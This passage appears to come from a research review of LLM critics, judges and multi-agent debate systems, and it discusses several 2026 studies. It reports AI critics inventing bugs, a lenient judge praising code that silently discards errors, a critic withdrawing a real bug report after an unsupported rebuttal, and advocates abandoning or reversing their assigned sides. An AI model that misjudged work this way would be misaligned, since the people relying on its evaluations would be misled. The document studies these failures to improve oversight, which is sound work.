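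where *λ* is a number that the designer sets. Take a criticism with a reward score of 0.9 and two highlights, and another with a score of 0.7 and five highlights. If *λ* is 0.05, the totals are 1.00 and 0.95, so the shorter criticism wins. If *λ* is 0.1, they are 1.10 and 1.20, and the longer one wins.

Each extra highlight gives the critic another chance to catch a bug or invent one. A higher *λ* therefore favours detection at the risk of more false alarms, as an instruction to be thorough might. The reward score limits false alarms by favouring criticisms that people would rate highly, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* reports that the procedure produces longer criticisms with proportionally fewer invented or trivial problems. The version that OpenAI mainly tested highlighted about four passages per piece of code.

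The human ratings also help explain why researchers report detection more often than false alarms. According to AIwire, the trainers agreed much more about whether a criticism mentioned a particular known bug than about whether a complaint was trivial. Checking whether a criticism mentions a planted bug is fairly easy, but deciding whether every other complaint is false or merely unimportant takes much more judgment.

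### Confidence as a filter on objections

A critic could also object freely while a program discarded the objections the critic had little confidence in. This would work if critics were less confident in the problems they invented than in the real ones they found. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the probabilities of the tokens it writes are one possible measure of its confidence.

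*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) examined these probabilities in debates about how to grade student essays. A "constructor" argued for a range of scores, and an "auditor" looked for weaknesses in the constructor's reading of the essay. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini. The auditor was a little less confident than the constructor through most of its response. GPT-5-mini then rated the reasoning in each response and flagged critical failures.

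Keramati and colleagues measured how well confidence predicted those flags with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a program gives every response a suspicion score, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.804 for the constructor and 0.634 for the auditor, so confidence predicted the flags much less well for the agent whose job was to object.

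Both numbers concern GPT-5-mini's flag, which covers invented evidence, serious contradictions, incoherent writing and breaches of the agent's role, so neither measures whether an objection was true. An auditor that correctly identified a weakness could still be flagged for giving the essay a final score, which its role forbade. The flag could also miss a mistaken objection if it was coherent and used real quotations from the essay.

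The figures are also probably optimistic, because Keramati and colleagues tried many summaries of the probabilities, such as their average or variability in different parts of a response, and reported the strongest result for each of two sets of essays. They describe the results as preliminary and have tested only essay grading, with one model in the debates and one as judge.

Even if the AUROC of 0.634 did apply to false objections, the filter would be weak. If the scores for true and false objections form two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that discards 10% of true objections would discard only about 21% of false ones, compared with 47% for an AUROC of 0.804. In a queue with ten false flags for every real one, the auditor's filter would leave nearly nine false flags for each remaining real one.

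Lin and colleagues' work on labels is a more direct test, because their critics estimated whether a label was wrong and the correct labels were available. For models that expose their token probabilities, they asked whether there was an error and calculated

estimated probability of error = *P*("yes") / (*P*("yes") + *P*("no")).

They also tried measuring how predictable the critic's written reasoning was, which is closer to Keramati and colleagues' approach. Methods that used token probabilities beat the best critic that stated its estimate in words, but only on two of the six collections. This is partly because the strongest models did not expose their token probabilities, so the comparison reflects which critics were available more than which measure of confidence is best.

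Stated error estimates did contain useful information. On one collection of images, GPT-4o labelled 88.5% correctly and then estimated the probability that each of its labels was wrong. People reviewed the 11.5% it rated most likely to be wrong, a number equal to the number of errors. An image classifier that Lin and colleagues trained on the corrected labels reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 81.6% without the review and 88.7% with human labels throughout. The review closed more than half of the gap between unreviewed and human labels, whereas checking the same number of labels at random would have corrected only about one error in nine.

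## Arbiters, and which model gets which role

An arbiter can check each of a critic's objections against the work and decide whether it holds, rather than relying on confidence alone, which is a weak filter. This is how a group separates valid objections from those an agent raised only because its role required them.

Take the hypothetical critic that flagged 80 of 100 faulty outputs and 180 of 900 sound ones. If an arbiter upholds 90% of the correct flags and 20% of the wrong ones, 72 correct flags and 36 wrong ones remain, and precision rises from 31% to 67%. With *u* for the share of correct flags that the arbiter upholds and *v* for the share of wrong ones,

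precision = *bDu* / (*bDu* + (1 − *b*)*Fv*).

An arbiter that upholds 90% of right flags and 90% of wrong ones leaves precision at 31% and loses eight real faults. An arbiter therefore helps only if it upholds right flags much more often than wrong ones (*u* well above *v*), and even a good one usually loses some real faults.

### Splitting a lenient judge into four roles

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) proposes a design for judging code in which the arbiter checks objections against a set of agreed facts. The design was meant to fix a lenient judge, a single model that scored software projects from 1 to 5 on qualities such as robustness. One project contained a service that kept allocating memory without releasing it and would eventually crash. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1. In another project, the code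 silently discarded every error, and the judge praised this as defensive. It had noticed the construct but misjudged its value, so telling it to look more carefully would probably not have helped.

Wahi argues that a single judge has to gather facts, weigh them favourably, weigh them critically and reach a verdict all at once, and that the verdict tends to follow the favourable reading. Wahi proposes giving each job to a separate role but has not run this setup, so the following trace of the memory leak is hypothetical.

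An examiner first lists facts about the code and is not allowed to score or praise it. The examiner might record that a loop allocates memory on every pass, that nothing releases the memory, and that the service closes its database connections after each request.

An advocate then argues for the highest score the record supports. For example, it could point to the clear structure and ask for a 4. The design relies on the advocate to keep arguing its side, which agents do not always do.

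A challenger is told to argue the opposite case, which encourages it to invent objections. For example, it might correctly object that the service leaks memory but also falsely claim that the service leaves database connections open.

An adjudicator checks both objections against the record. It rejects the one about connections, because the record shows that they close, and confirms the leak. Under a fixed rule, a verified critical leak limits the robustness score to 2. The overall score cannot exceed any individual score of 3 or below, so it is also limited to 2. The adjudicator writes its reasons before its scores and may still give a 1, as the human expert did, but it can no longer raise the score back to 4 because of good naming.

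The adjudicator can use the record to reject an objection, however persuasively the challenger argued it. But this only works if the record is right. If the examiner missed a clean-up function in another file, the adjudicator would confirm a leak that does not exist, and the cap would impose a heavy penalty for one false alarm. The cap also leaves more room for leniency than Wahi suggests, because an agent still has to decide whether a leak is "critical".

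### What Wahi tested

Wahi did test two parts of the design, score caps and reasoning before scoring, by adding them to the single judge's prompt. The table shows how often the judge's score exactly matched the reference score for 54 projects, and how far apart the two scores were on average. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches | Average distance |
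|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 of 54 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 25 of 54 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 of 54 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for event subscriptions left open | 23 of 54 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 of 54 | 0.57 |

Only the last change clearly helped, and it produced just five more matches than round 5 and three more than the original instructions. Wahi ran each version once. Senior engineers provided the reference scores for only 15 of the projects, and a language model tuned to agree with them provided the other 39.

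The caps' failure is a bad sign for a design whose challenger depends on them. But round 6 left the scoring instructions unchanged, so the caps may have started to help once the judge had to reason first. A program could also enforce a cap after the adjudicator confirmed a defect, whereas the single judge could ignore its instructions. Wahi makes no performance claims for the four roles together and warns that they could produce a well-argued debate and then the same lenient verdict, using four model calls instead of one.

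### Extra roles, a larger model or more attempts

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared extra roles with two simpler ways of using more computation, which were running a larger model and asking the same model several times. The study used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims examined by fact-checking organisations. Every method received the same evidence for a claim, usually eight passages, which mixed the fact-checkers' evidence with passages about other claims. No method could search for more. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, not enough information and conflicting evidence.

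The method with roles, called a Tribunal, splits the arbiter's job between a model and a program. An advocate and a challenger each submit quotations from the packet and state whether they support or refute the claim. The program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then reads them without knowing who submitted them or what they are supposed to show. The program admits a finding only if the auditor reads it the same way as the agent that submitted it and the finding passes some further rules. If all admitted findings agree, their shared reading is the verdict. If no findings are admitted, the Tribunal abstains, which counts as "not enough information".

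Hiding the intended meaning from the auditor is a sensible safeguard against objections raised only to fill a role. Because the prompt also tells the advocate and the challenger never to invent an opposing position, this challenger is closer to a critic, and the experiment tests extra roles but not forced opposition.

In the results below, 9B and 27B are Qwen 3.5 models with about 9 and 27 billion parameters. Gemma and Nemotron, which come from other developers, have about 31 and 33 billion.

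| Method | Correct verdicts of 300 | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, 9B | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| One judge, 27B | 156 | 3,824 | 123 |
| One judge, Gemma | 157 | 3,909 | 59 |
| One judge, Nemotron | 99 | 3,585 | 18 |
| Vote over five readings, 9B | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal, all 9B | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| Tribunal, all 27B | 156 | 16,709 | 299 |
| Tribunal, 9B with a 27B auditor | 153 | 17,449 | 176 |
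| Tribunal, 27B with a 9B auditor | 161 | 16,510 | 136 |
| Tribunal, 27B with a Gemma auditor | 164 | 16,723 | 169 |
| Tribunal, three model families | 161 | 17,876 | 169 |
| 9B judge, overruled by the 9B Tribunal | 195 | about 21,000 | 157 |

By itself, the 9B Tribunal used more than four times as much text as the 9B judge and got 22 fewer claims right. Its verdicts were at least as accurate as the judge's definite ones (78% right, against 75%), but it abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the judge had got right. It also almost never gave the verdict that evidence conflicted, which was correct for 45 claims.

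The Tribunal did better as a second opinion. In the last row of the table, its verdict replaced the judge's whenever it reached one. This combination got nine more claims right than the judge alone, an improvement of 3 percentage points (95% interval 0 to 6). It got one fewer right than the vote, at a similar cost. The roles therefore did no better than five readings by the same model, although they left quotations that a person could check.

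Pavlíček and colleagues also report the counts that were missing for the Catfish Agent. Of the judge's answers, the Tribunal corrected 16 of the 114 that were wrong (14%) and turned 7 of the 186 that were right into wrong ones (3.8%). If those rates held, the Tribunal would stop improving accuracy once the judge was right about 79% of the time. With a judge that was right 90% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about two points.

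The larger judges did worse mainly because they answered "not enough information" more often. The 27B model gave that answer 151 times, compared with 93 for the 9B model. One claim named two men who went to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The 27B model answered "not enough information", while the 9B model accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed their prompts using the 9B model and switched off extended reasoning for every model, so their results don't show that larger models generally judge worse. The results are still a reason to test a larger judge before paying for it.

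### Roles without a measurable benefit

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, also compared groups with and without explicit roles. The roles varied with the task and included an evidence reader, a skeptic, a verifier and a synthesizer. They had no detectable effect when the groups answered the same questions and differed only in whether they had roles.

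Some of their raw scores give a very different impression. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, groups that saw only the question scored 32% to 39%, and groups with roles scored 67% to 76%. The groups with roles probably did better because they also had the evidence, since one of the roles was to read it. Groups with evidence tools and no roles scored 74% to 78%. When the groups being compared did not differ in evidence, the gains disappeared. On financial questions, adding roles to groups that already had tools changed the score by +2, −4 and −4 points in three setups. On ethical questions, the changes were +5, +2, 0 and −7. Each setup usually had only 100 questions, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

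### Matching models to roles

Even if roles add little on average, the choice of model for each one could matter. In the Tribunal, it mattered mostly for the auditor. When Pavlíček and colleagues changed the size of the auditor, 19% to 20% of the claims changed between right and wrong. When they changed the size of the proposing model, which played the advocate and challenger, 8% to 10% changed, close to the 8% that changed when they only reordered the passages. Nemotron was by far the worst judge but did no visible harm as a challenger. The arbiter's model should therefore be chosen with the most care, and its behaviour as a judge on similar material is a better guide than its size.

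A different model family didn't make the auditor more independent. Pavlíček and colleagues measured how much two judges' errors overlapped with

error consistency = (*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *c* is the share of claims on which both are right or both are wrong, and *e* is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. It is 0 if their errors coincide only by chance and 1 if they make errors on exactly the same claims. The 27B model and Gemma scored 0.78, while the two sizes of Qwen scored only 0.52. A designer who wants an arbiter with different blind spots has to measure the overlap, because the developer's name does not reveal it.

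In *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) assigned models to roles separately for each question. They used Liang and colleagues' three roles, with Claude 3.5, Nova Premier and Pixtral Large as the candidates. Each model wrote a trial response for every role, and all three models then scored the responses from 1 to 5 against criteria for that role. Each role went to the model with the highest average score, and one model could get several roles.

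On GPQA's 448 science questions, this matching scored 59.2%. Using Claude for every role scored 54.2%, Nova 52.5% and Pixtral 44.6%, while three random assignments scored between 50.7% and 55.6%. Claude and Pixtral scored almost the same when answering alone (44.4% and 43.1%), so a model's solo score doesn't reliably predict how well it will debate. The abstract gives a maximum gain of 74.8% over using one model throughout, but the largest relative gain in the published tables is about 33%.

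It is uncertain how much of the improvement comes from giving models suitable roles. The scoring criteria include reaching the right answer, so the models already review each other's answers to the question during the selection stage. With three models and three roles, this stage requires nine trial responses and nine reviews before the debate begins. Zhang, Kim and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but do not measure it or compare their method with a vote among the three models. A useful control would skip the debate and submit the answer from the highest-rated trial response.

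Their criteria could also reward false disagreement. In one example, a candidate for the negative role agreed with the affirmative side's wrong answer, and a reviewer gave it 2 for failing to play its role. Another candidate objected, gave the right answer and scored 5. The scoring favoured the right answer here because the affirmative side was wrong, but if that side had been right, the same criterion would have penalised the candidate that correctly agreed.

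### Who speaks last

The order in which agents speak can also affect the result. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) changed only the order of the agents and their answers in debates among peers without adversarial prompts. Putting the agents with correct answers last raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model by 22.8% on both logic and geometry problems. GPT-4o-mini gained 3.2% to 4.0%.

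Using that ordering requires already knowing the answer, so Zhang, Zheng and colleagues instead placed the agent whose answer agreed most with the others' at the end. On the logic problems, this raised accuracy by 8.8% for the same small model and 2.0% for GPT-4o-mini. However, this is risky for a group with a dissenter, because it gives the most influential position to the majority, which a lone correct objector has to overcome.

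These experiments measured the bias in debaters, but an arbiter could have it too, as Liang and colleagues' judge may have. A simple check is to show the arbiter the same arguments in both orders and treat the verdict as unsettled if it changes.

### How a correct objection becomes a wrong verdict

An arbiter can understand an objection and still give it the wrong weight. In one of Wahi's contract reviews, an agent correctly flagged an illegal three-year term with automatic renewal, but the judge marked the agent wrong because it had not also flagged a stray semicolon. A human expert disagreed with the judge. Yao and colleagues found that making a judge more agreeable hardly changed accuracy, and a different manner would not have fixed this error either, because the judge misjudged what matters in a contract.

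Some arbiters also avoid deciding. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an earlier study of debates about claims in which an untrained moderator defaulted to neutral verdicts even when the evidence was decisive. Training it on artificial debates corrected this.

A fixed rule can do the same damage after the arbiter has judged correctly. One claim in Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. The evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and three of the four single judges (9B, 27B and Gemma) refuted the claim. In the all-27B Tribunal, the advocate and the challenger both quoted the figures, and the auditor agreed that they refuted it. But a rule required the claim to state the period for any numerical comparison. This claim didn't, so the program threw out the finding and the Tribunal abstained, as did the other five versions. Such rules blocked 6% to 15%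 of the findings that agents proposed. Wahi favours fixed rules because agents can't argue them away, but this also means that agents can't get an exception when one is justified.

A weak arbiter can also uphold a false objection. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the fact-checkers' evidence, one packet for the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals" included a passage about a prank website called React 365. Both proposing agents quoted it as refuting the claim, and the 9B auditor agreed. The quotation was genuine, so the program issued the verdict. The 27B auditor rejected the same quotation.

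It is hard to estimate how often the arbiter is to blame when a group fails. Pitre and colleagues found "moderator or hierarchy failure" in 42.9% of 3,211 failed debates, but that label mostly covers groups that kept changing direction. The narrower category, in which the final step selected or combined answers badly, appeared in 219 debates, or about 7%. A language model assigned these labels knowing that the debates had failed, so both figures are approximate.

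Where possible, an arbiter should test an objection and not just read about it. Wahi also ran a system in which one agent proposed changes to another agent's prompt and a third approved or rejected them by reading the text. Six of the approved changes made the results worse, in one case lowering a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system caught all six only because it ran the evaluation again after each change. But testing uses far more tokens than reading. In one run with 100 cases, the agents' whole discussion used about 15,000 tokens and the evaluation about 45 million.

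## Advocates who abandon their role in political analysis

An arbiter like Wahi's cannot weigh both sides if an agent stops arguing for one of them. Juergen Dietrich tested whether agents keep arguing their assigned sides in TRUST, a system that rates political statements. One agent must read each statement charitably and another critically, and both receive fact-checking results. When an agent thought the facts were against its role, it usually gave up the role and sometimes argued for the other side.

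### How TRUST rates a statement

*Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) describes the system, in which a fact-checking agent passes its findings to three advocates. Each advocate scores the statement from −2 to +2 on its factual argument (called Logos), its respect for opponents and social groups, and its emotional appeal. The critical advocate runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the balanced one on GPT-5.2 and the charitable one on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Charity here means interpreting a statement in its strongest plausible form.

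The arbiter is a simple program that takes the median of the three scores on each dimension and converts the result to a grade from A to E. TRUST treats disagreement among its advocates as a sign that a statement needs another review, so if the scores vary by more than a set threshold, each advocate sees the scores and reasoning of the other two and may revise its own.

### Measuring role fidelity

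Role fidelity is how consistently an agent argues the side it was assigned. To measure it, Dietrich wrote 30 English and 30 German statements, such as the claim that a $20 minimum wage would reduce poverty without significant job losses. In each setup, an advocate assessed each statement five times, producing 150 texts per language. Mistral Large then classified each text as critical if the advocate tried to undermine the statement, charitable if it tried to support it, and balanced if it did neither.

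If critical counts as −1, balanced as 0 and charitable as +1, then

drift = stance found in the text − stance assigned.

A charitable advocate has a drift of −1 if its text reads as balanced and −2 if it reads as critical. If it writes six charitable texts, three balanced ones and one critical one, its role fidelity is 60% and its average drift is −0.5. Dietrich also reports the average size of the drift regardless of direction, which ranges from 0 to 2.

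In ordinary runs of the system, 120 of the critical advocate's 150 texts read as critical, and 133 of the balanced advocate's 150 read as balanced. Only 15 of the charitable advocate's 150 texts read as charitable, while 69 read as critical. This was partly because the prompt stated that the fact-check "ALWAYS takes precedence" over what the advocates had learned in training. Dietrich therefore wrote a second prompt asking the charitable advocate to admit factual errors but still look for a "valid core" in the statement. With this prompt, 58 of Claude's 150 English texts read as charitable.

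No human labelled the texts, so some of these apparent failures may be classifier errors. Dietrich worked alone to build the pipeline, write the statements and run all the tests, and the results come from a preprint about this one system.

### When the facts are against the role

Dietrich grouped the English texts by the Logos score that came with them. The table shows how many in each group matched the assigned role. Some counts are calculated from percentages.

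| Logos score | Charitable role (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Critical role (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | no cases | 22 of 22 |
| −1 (selectively distorted) | 0 of 75 | 56 of 72 |
| 0 (opinion or unverifiable) | 18 of 35 | 0 of 2 |
| +1 (largely plausible) | 40 of 40 | 0 of 32 |
| +2 (factually verified) | no cases | 0 of 22 |

Dietrich uses the term "epistemic floor effect" to describe how the charitable advocate cannot maintain its role when faced with a contradicting fact-check. The second prompt helped with statements scored 0, which had produced almost no charitable texts before, but not with those scored −1.

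The critical advocate had the opposite problem, which Dietrich calls role-prior conflict. The model's knowledge from training overrides its instruction to criticise a statement that is true or widely accepted. In two of five runs, for example, the critical advocate defended the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, which many economists accept. But this advocate also received fact-checks, so the experiment can't show whether it defended the claim because of its training or because of what it had just read.

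Dietrich also sees an asymmetry between the roles. A contradicting fact always made the charitable advocate abandon its role, whereas the critical advocate stayed in role 78% of the time at a Logos score of −1. Dietrich compares this to the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that one counterexample can refute a universal claim, while no number of confirming cases can prove it.

The table does not support that comparison. At −1 the facts favour the critical advocate, so the 78% measures how often it criticised a statement that deserved criticism. The facts are against it when statements score +1 or +2, and there it stayed in role in none of 54 texts. The charitable advocate also never stayed in role when the facts were against it. When the facts were on their side, the charitable advocate always stayed in role and the critical one sometimes did not. Even this difference might come from the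 models, since a different model played each role.

The advocates also assigned the Logos scores. A critical advocate that gives a statement +2 for factual argument has already stopped criticising it, so the table partly shows that advocates who score a statement highly also approve of it in writing. Changing the fact-checker gives more direct evidence. On the German statements, Perplexity's model found an average of 2.5 contradictions per statement, compared with 1.3 for Gemini, and Claude's fidelity to the charitable role fell from 48% to 33%, which fits the floor effect. But the same change made no significant difference to Claude on the English statements or to Mistral Large in either language.

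### Reversing a role or dropping it

Dietrich also gave the charitable role to Mistral Large and found that it stayed in role more often than Claude in both languages and with both fact-checkers. On the English statements with Gemini as fact-checker, Mistral Large stayed in role 67% of the time and Claude 39%. Dietrich reports that when the models left the role, Claude switched to the critical side and Mistral Large became neutral.

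The published averages make it possible to work out how many texts took each stance. Six of Mistral Large's runs are missing.

| English texts by the charitable advocate | Charitable | Balanced | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all 150 | 58 | 35 | 57 |
| Mistral Large, all 144 | 96 | 33 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 75 scored −1 | 0 | 18 | 57 |
| Mistral Large, 32 scored −1 | 10 | 8 | 14 |

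Claude reversed sides far more often overall than Mistral Large. But Mistral Large also reversed sides, and when it gave a statement a score of −1, it became critical more often than neutral. Much of the difference is because Claude gave that score to half of its texts and Mistral Large to fewer than a quarter. Mistral Large may have been more faithful to its role, since the prompt asked for generous scores, or it may have been a more lenient judge of facts. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because another of Dietrich's tables, apparently for the same Claude setup, implies about 30 reversals instead of 57.

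Mistral Large was also the classifier, so it judged its own texts and might have identified its own style of charitable writing more easily than Claude's. The effective sample sizes are also smaller than the number of runs, because five runs on the same statement are not independent. Even so, Mistral Large led by 15 to 36 points in all four comparisons, which is a good reason to test several models before assigning the role.

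Mistral Large's fidelity was almost the same in English and German (67% and 68%), and Dietrich concludes that language matters little. However, the German statements are a different set, and some are specific to German politics, so the difference in subject matter could hide an effect of language.

### Two advocates on one side

If the charitable advocate criticizes the statement it was assigned to defend, TRUST still appears to contain two opposed readers, although both are arguing against the statement. Someone who reads this criticism might conclude that even a sympathetic reader could find nothing to defend.

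The reversal also affects the grade. Suppose the critical, balanced and charitable advocates give Logos scores of −1, 0 and +1. The median is 0 and the sample variance is 1. If the charitable advocate switches to −1, the median falls to −1 and the variance to about 0.33. TRUST normally starts a second round when the variance exceeds 0.8. If it uses sample variance, the original scores would trigger a second round but the new ones would not, so the reversal lowers the grade and also prevents a check that might have revealed it. A switch to a neutral score of 0 would also make the variance too low for a second round, but the median would stay at 0.

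A low count of disagreements can mean that a statement is uncontroversial or that the roles have failed. Dietrich had one model at a time play all three advocates, and lowered the disagreement threshold for a second round to 0.2 so that more runs would reach one. On ten ideological statements, assessed five times each, Gemini's advocates reached a second round in 47 of 50 runs, Claude's in 36 and GPT-5.2's in 10. The statements were the same for every model, so the count depended partly on the model. Dietrich suspects that GPT-5.2's own views overrode its roles.

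Agreement after discussion is ambiguous in the same way. TRUST's usual mixture of models reached consensus in 61% of its second rounds, compared with 30% to 45% for groups built on one model. Dietrich counts this as a strength and attributes it to the advocates' distinct perspectives. But the mixture's charitable advocate is Claude, so some of the consensus may have come from an advocate that had already changed sides.

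### Whether yielding is a fault

An advocate that gives up its position when a fact decisively refutes it may be behaving well. Charity means giving a statement its strongest plausible reading, and when no favourable reading is plausible, it is honest to say so. Most users would be worse off with an agent that kept defending a false claim because of its role. A fidelity score of 100% would therefore be alarming if some of the statements were false.

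This defence covers only part of what Claude did. Claude left its role for every statement it scored −1 (selectively distorted), but a distorted statement can still contain something worth defending, which is what the second prompt called for. Claude's fidelity was also much lower on ideologically charged English statements (18%) than on economic and social policy (48%) or contested evidence (50%). One of the charged statements describes cutting federal funding to certain cities as "a legitimate policy tool". A fact-check can correct the factual claims behind such a statement, but it can't settle whether the policy is legitimate, which is partly a question of values. The fact-checks could also be wrong, since models produced them and Dietrich did not verify them independently.

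Agents given political roles also drift from their positions in debates that no single fact can settle. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), GPT-3.5 played a Republican, a Democrat and an agent with no assigned politics, whose views indicated the model's own bias. When that agent leaned to one side, the partisan on the other side moved significantly toward its opponent. When it leaned neither way, the two partisans tended to converge on a middle position. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) similarly reports that a Republican agent gradually moved toward a neutral position while the Democrat stayed fairly stable. A system meant to represent both parties would lose part of one side's view through such drift, even though the agents weren't conceding to evidence.

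Pressure can also make agents hold to their roles more firmly. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that counterarguments made political personas adhere more strongly to their ideology, and that the design of the persona mattered more than the choice of model. Its prompts specified a political orientation, a tone and a psychological style, so how well an agent keeps to its role may depend heavily on how fully the prompt describes that role.

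An agent may also defer to another agent rather than to the facts, as Qiu and Gill's critic did when it withdrew its report of a real bug after an unsupported rebuttal. In Dietrich's worked example of a second round, GPT-5.2 played the balanced advocate and first gave the minimum-wage statement a Logos score of 0 because the research was mixed. After seeing a −1 from the critical advocate and a 0 from the charitable one, it lowered its score to −1. It still described the evidence as mixed and noted that it had no fact-check, but it now called the statement one-sided.

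Even a change like this might have happened without the other agents. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five GPT-4o agents multiple-choice questions they had disagreed on and asked them to reconsider without seeing one another's answers. The agents changed 37% of their answers. A similar control for TRUST would run each advocate with no fact-check, with an accurate one, and with one altered to reverse its conclusion. That would show how often an advocate leaves its role without a fact-check, and whether a false fact-check makes it do so as readily as an accurate one.

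### Which tasks need a fixed role

In fact-checking, an advocate should yield because the user wants to know whether a claim is true. Pavlíček and colleagues' Tribunal allowed this. A survey of political opinion needs an advocate that admits the factual errors in a statement and still explains why people hold the view. A challenger may stay in role more easily on questions of opinion, because a fact-check can contradict less of what it argues.

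The case for holding a position to the end is clearest when agents debate before an outside judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defend a true statement about a little-known technology and another copy defend a false one. They required each debater to keep to one coherent line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise say the same thing in different words. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Their accuracy did not improve when a single adviser argued for one answer. Results for AI judges were mixed. The study did not include debaters who were free to concede, so it doesn't show how much the requirement contributed.

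Models can argue against their own views when asked, at least on questions without a factual answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded which side four models took on 145 moral and other subjective questions, then had them debate both sides. The models won more often when defending their own view. Yet when GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's view as clearer and more relevant. The wins are hard to interpret because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually chose the same side of a question whoever defended it. If the judge's views resembled the debaters', the debaters would have won more often with their own view even without arguing it better.

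A practical compromise for a system like TRUST would be to let an advocate state openly that it can't argue its assigned side. If the charitable advocate finds nothing to defend, it could write "no charitable reading found", and the program could report this separately and leave the advocate's score out of the median.

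## Challengers ordered to disagree on opinion questions

A challenger strictly ordered to disagree cannot tell readers when nobody in the group holds the view it defends, while an advocate that can report "no charitable reading found" can. In *What Does Multi-Agent LLM Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) gave agents a strict order to disagree on opinion questions, then recorded how the agents they opposed replied and whether those agents changed their answers. The replies changed far more than the answers did.

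### Fifty survey questions and three tones

The questions come from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection taken from international opinion surveys. Topics include whether Ukraine should join NATO, how much confidence to place in universities, and whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Qian removed questions about personal experience and questions that depended on an unnamed country, then chose 50 of the remaining 60 at random.

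Each agent first answered alone, choosing one of the survey's options and explaining its choice. It was told to give its own considered position rather than guess at public opinion. Agents in groups of two then took turns for four messages, while those in groups of three followed a fixed schedule of who replied to whom. The agents could read the opening answers and the earlier messages in their own line of discussion, but they had no web access and could not see one another's instructions. They ran on three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol) and two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling.

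A friendly instruction told an agent to look for common ground and concede readily. A neutral turn had no instruction about tone. A hostile instruction told the agent to "stress-test every position, including your own" and to agree only when "genuinely convinced after trying hard to refute". Because a hostile agent can still agree, the hostile instruction describes a demanding critic rather than a challenger.

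Qian also ran each line of discussion under two schedules of tones, which shared the first two messages and differed from the third onward. At the third message, the same agent answered the same exchange under two different tones, so any systematic difference between the two replies must come from the tone instruction.

### Five measurements

On each turn, an agent wrote a reply, labelled how much it agreed with the message it was answering, chose a survey option again and restated its position. Qian based five measurements on these outputs.

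| Measurement | What it compares or records | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported agreement | How far the agent says it agrees with the other agent's message | The agent's own label, on four levels |
| Agreement in the text | How far the reply really does agree | Gemini 3.8 Flash, which sees neither the label nor the tone |
| Change between turns | The agent's option and main conclusion before and after a message | The agent's choices, and Gemini's reading of its positions |
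| Probabilities | How likely each option is, and how strongly the agent endorses its earlier position | Token probabilities from the open-weight models |
| Change over the debate | The agent's first position and its last | The agent's choices, and Gemini's reading of its positions |

The two measures of agreement are about the other agent's message, and the rest are about the agent's own position. An agent can therefore disagree with a message and keep its answer, or agree with a message that changed its answer.

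One exchange about university education shows the difference. Inkling and GPT-5.6 Terra both began by completely disagreeing that university matters more for boys than for girls. Under the hostile instruction, Terra objected that university is not the best path for everyone and that calling it a fundamental human right went too far. It still labelled its reply "strongly agree" because it accepted Inkling's main point. Inkling largely accepted both corrections and labelled its own reply "leaning agree". Neither agent changed its original answer. When Inkling restated its position, it conceded that describing university as an absolute right went too far, although it had originally called education in general a right, not university specifically.

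A changed answer can also overstate how much a model's view has changed. When asked about the morality of homosexuality, Terra first chose "not a moral issue". Inkling argued that this could look like an evasion in a survey, and Terra switched to "morally acceptable". Terra still held that an orientation in itself needs no moral approval. Its answer counts as a switch, although it had mainly reinterpreted the survey question.

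The probability readings can detect smaller movements. To measure endorsement, Qian showed a model the position it had written before the latest message and asked for one letter from A (completely disagree) to G (completely agree). If the letters count as 1 to 7 and *p*(*k*) is the probability of the *k*th letter, then

mean endorsement = 1 × *p*(1) + 2 × *p*(2) + … + 7 × *p*(7).

A model that gives G a probability of 80% and F 20% scores 6.8. If those probabilities change to 60% and 40%, the score falls to 6.6, although G is still the most likely letter. Qian turned off extended reasoning for these readings but left it on when the same models wrote their messages, so a reading may not match the position a model would reach after reasoning.

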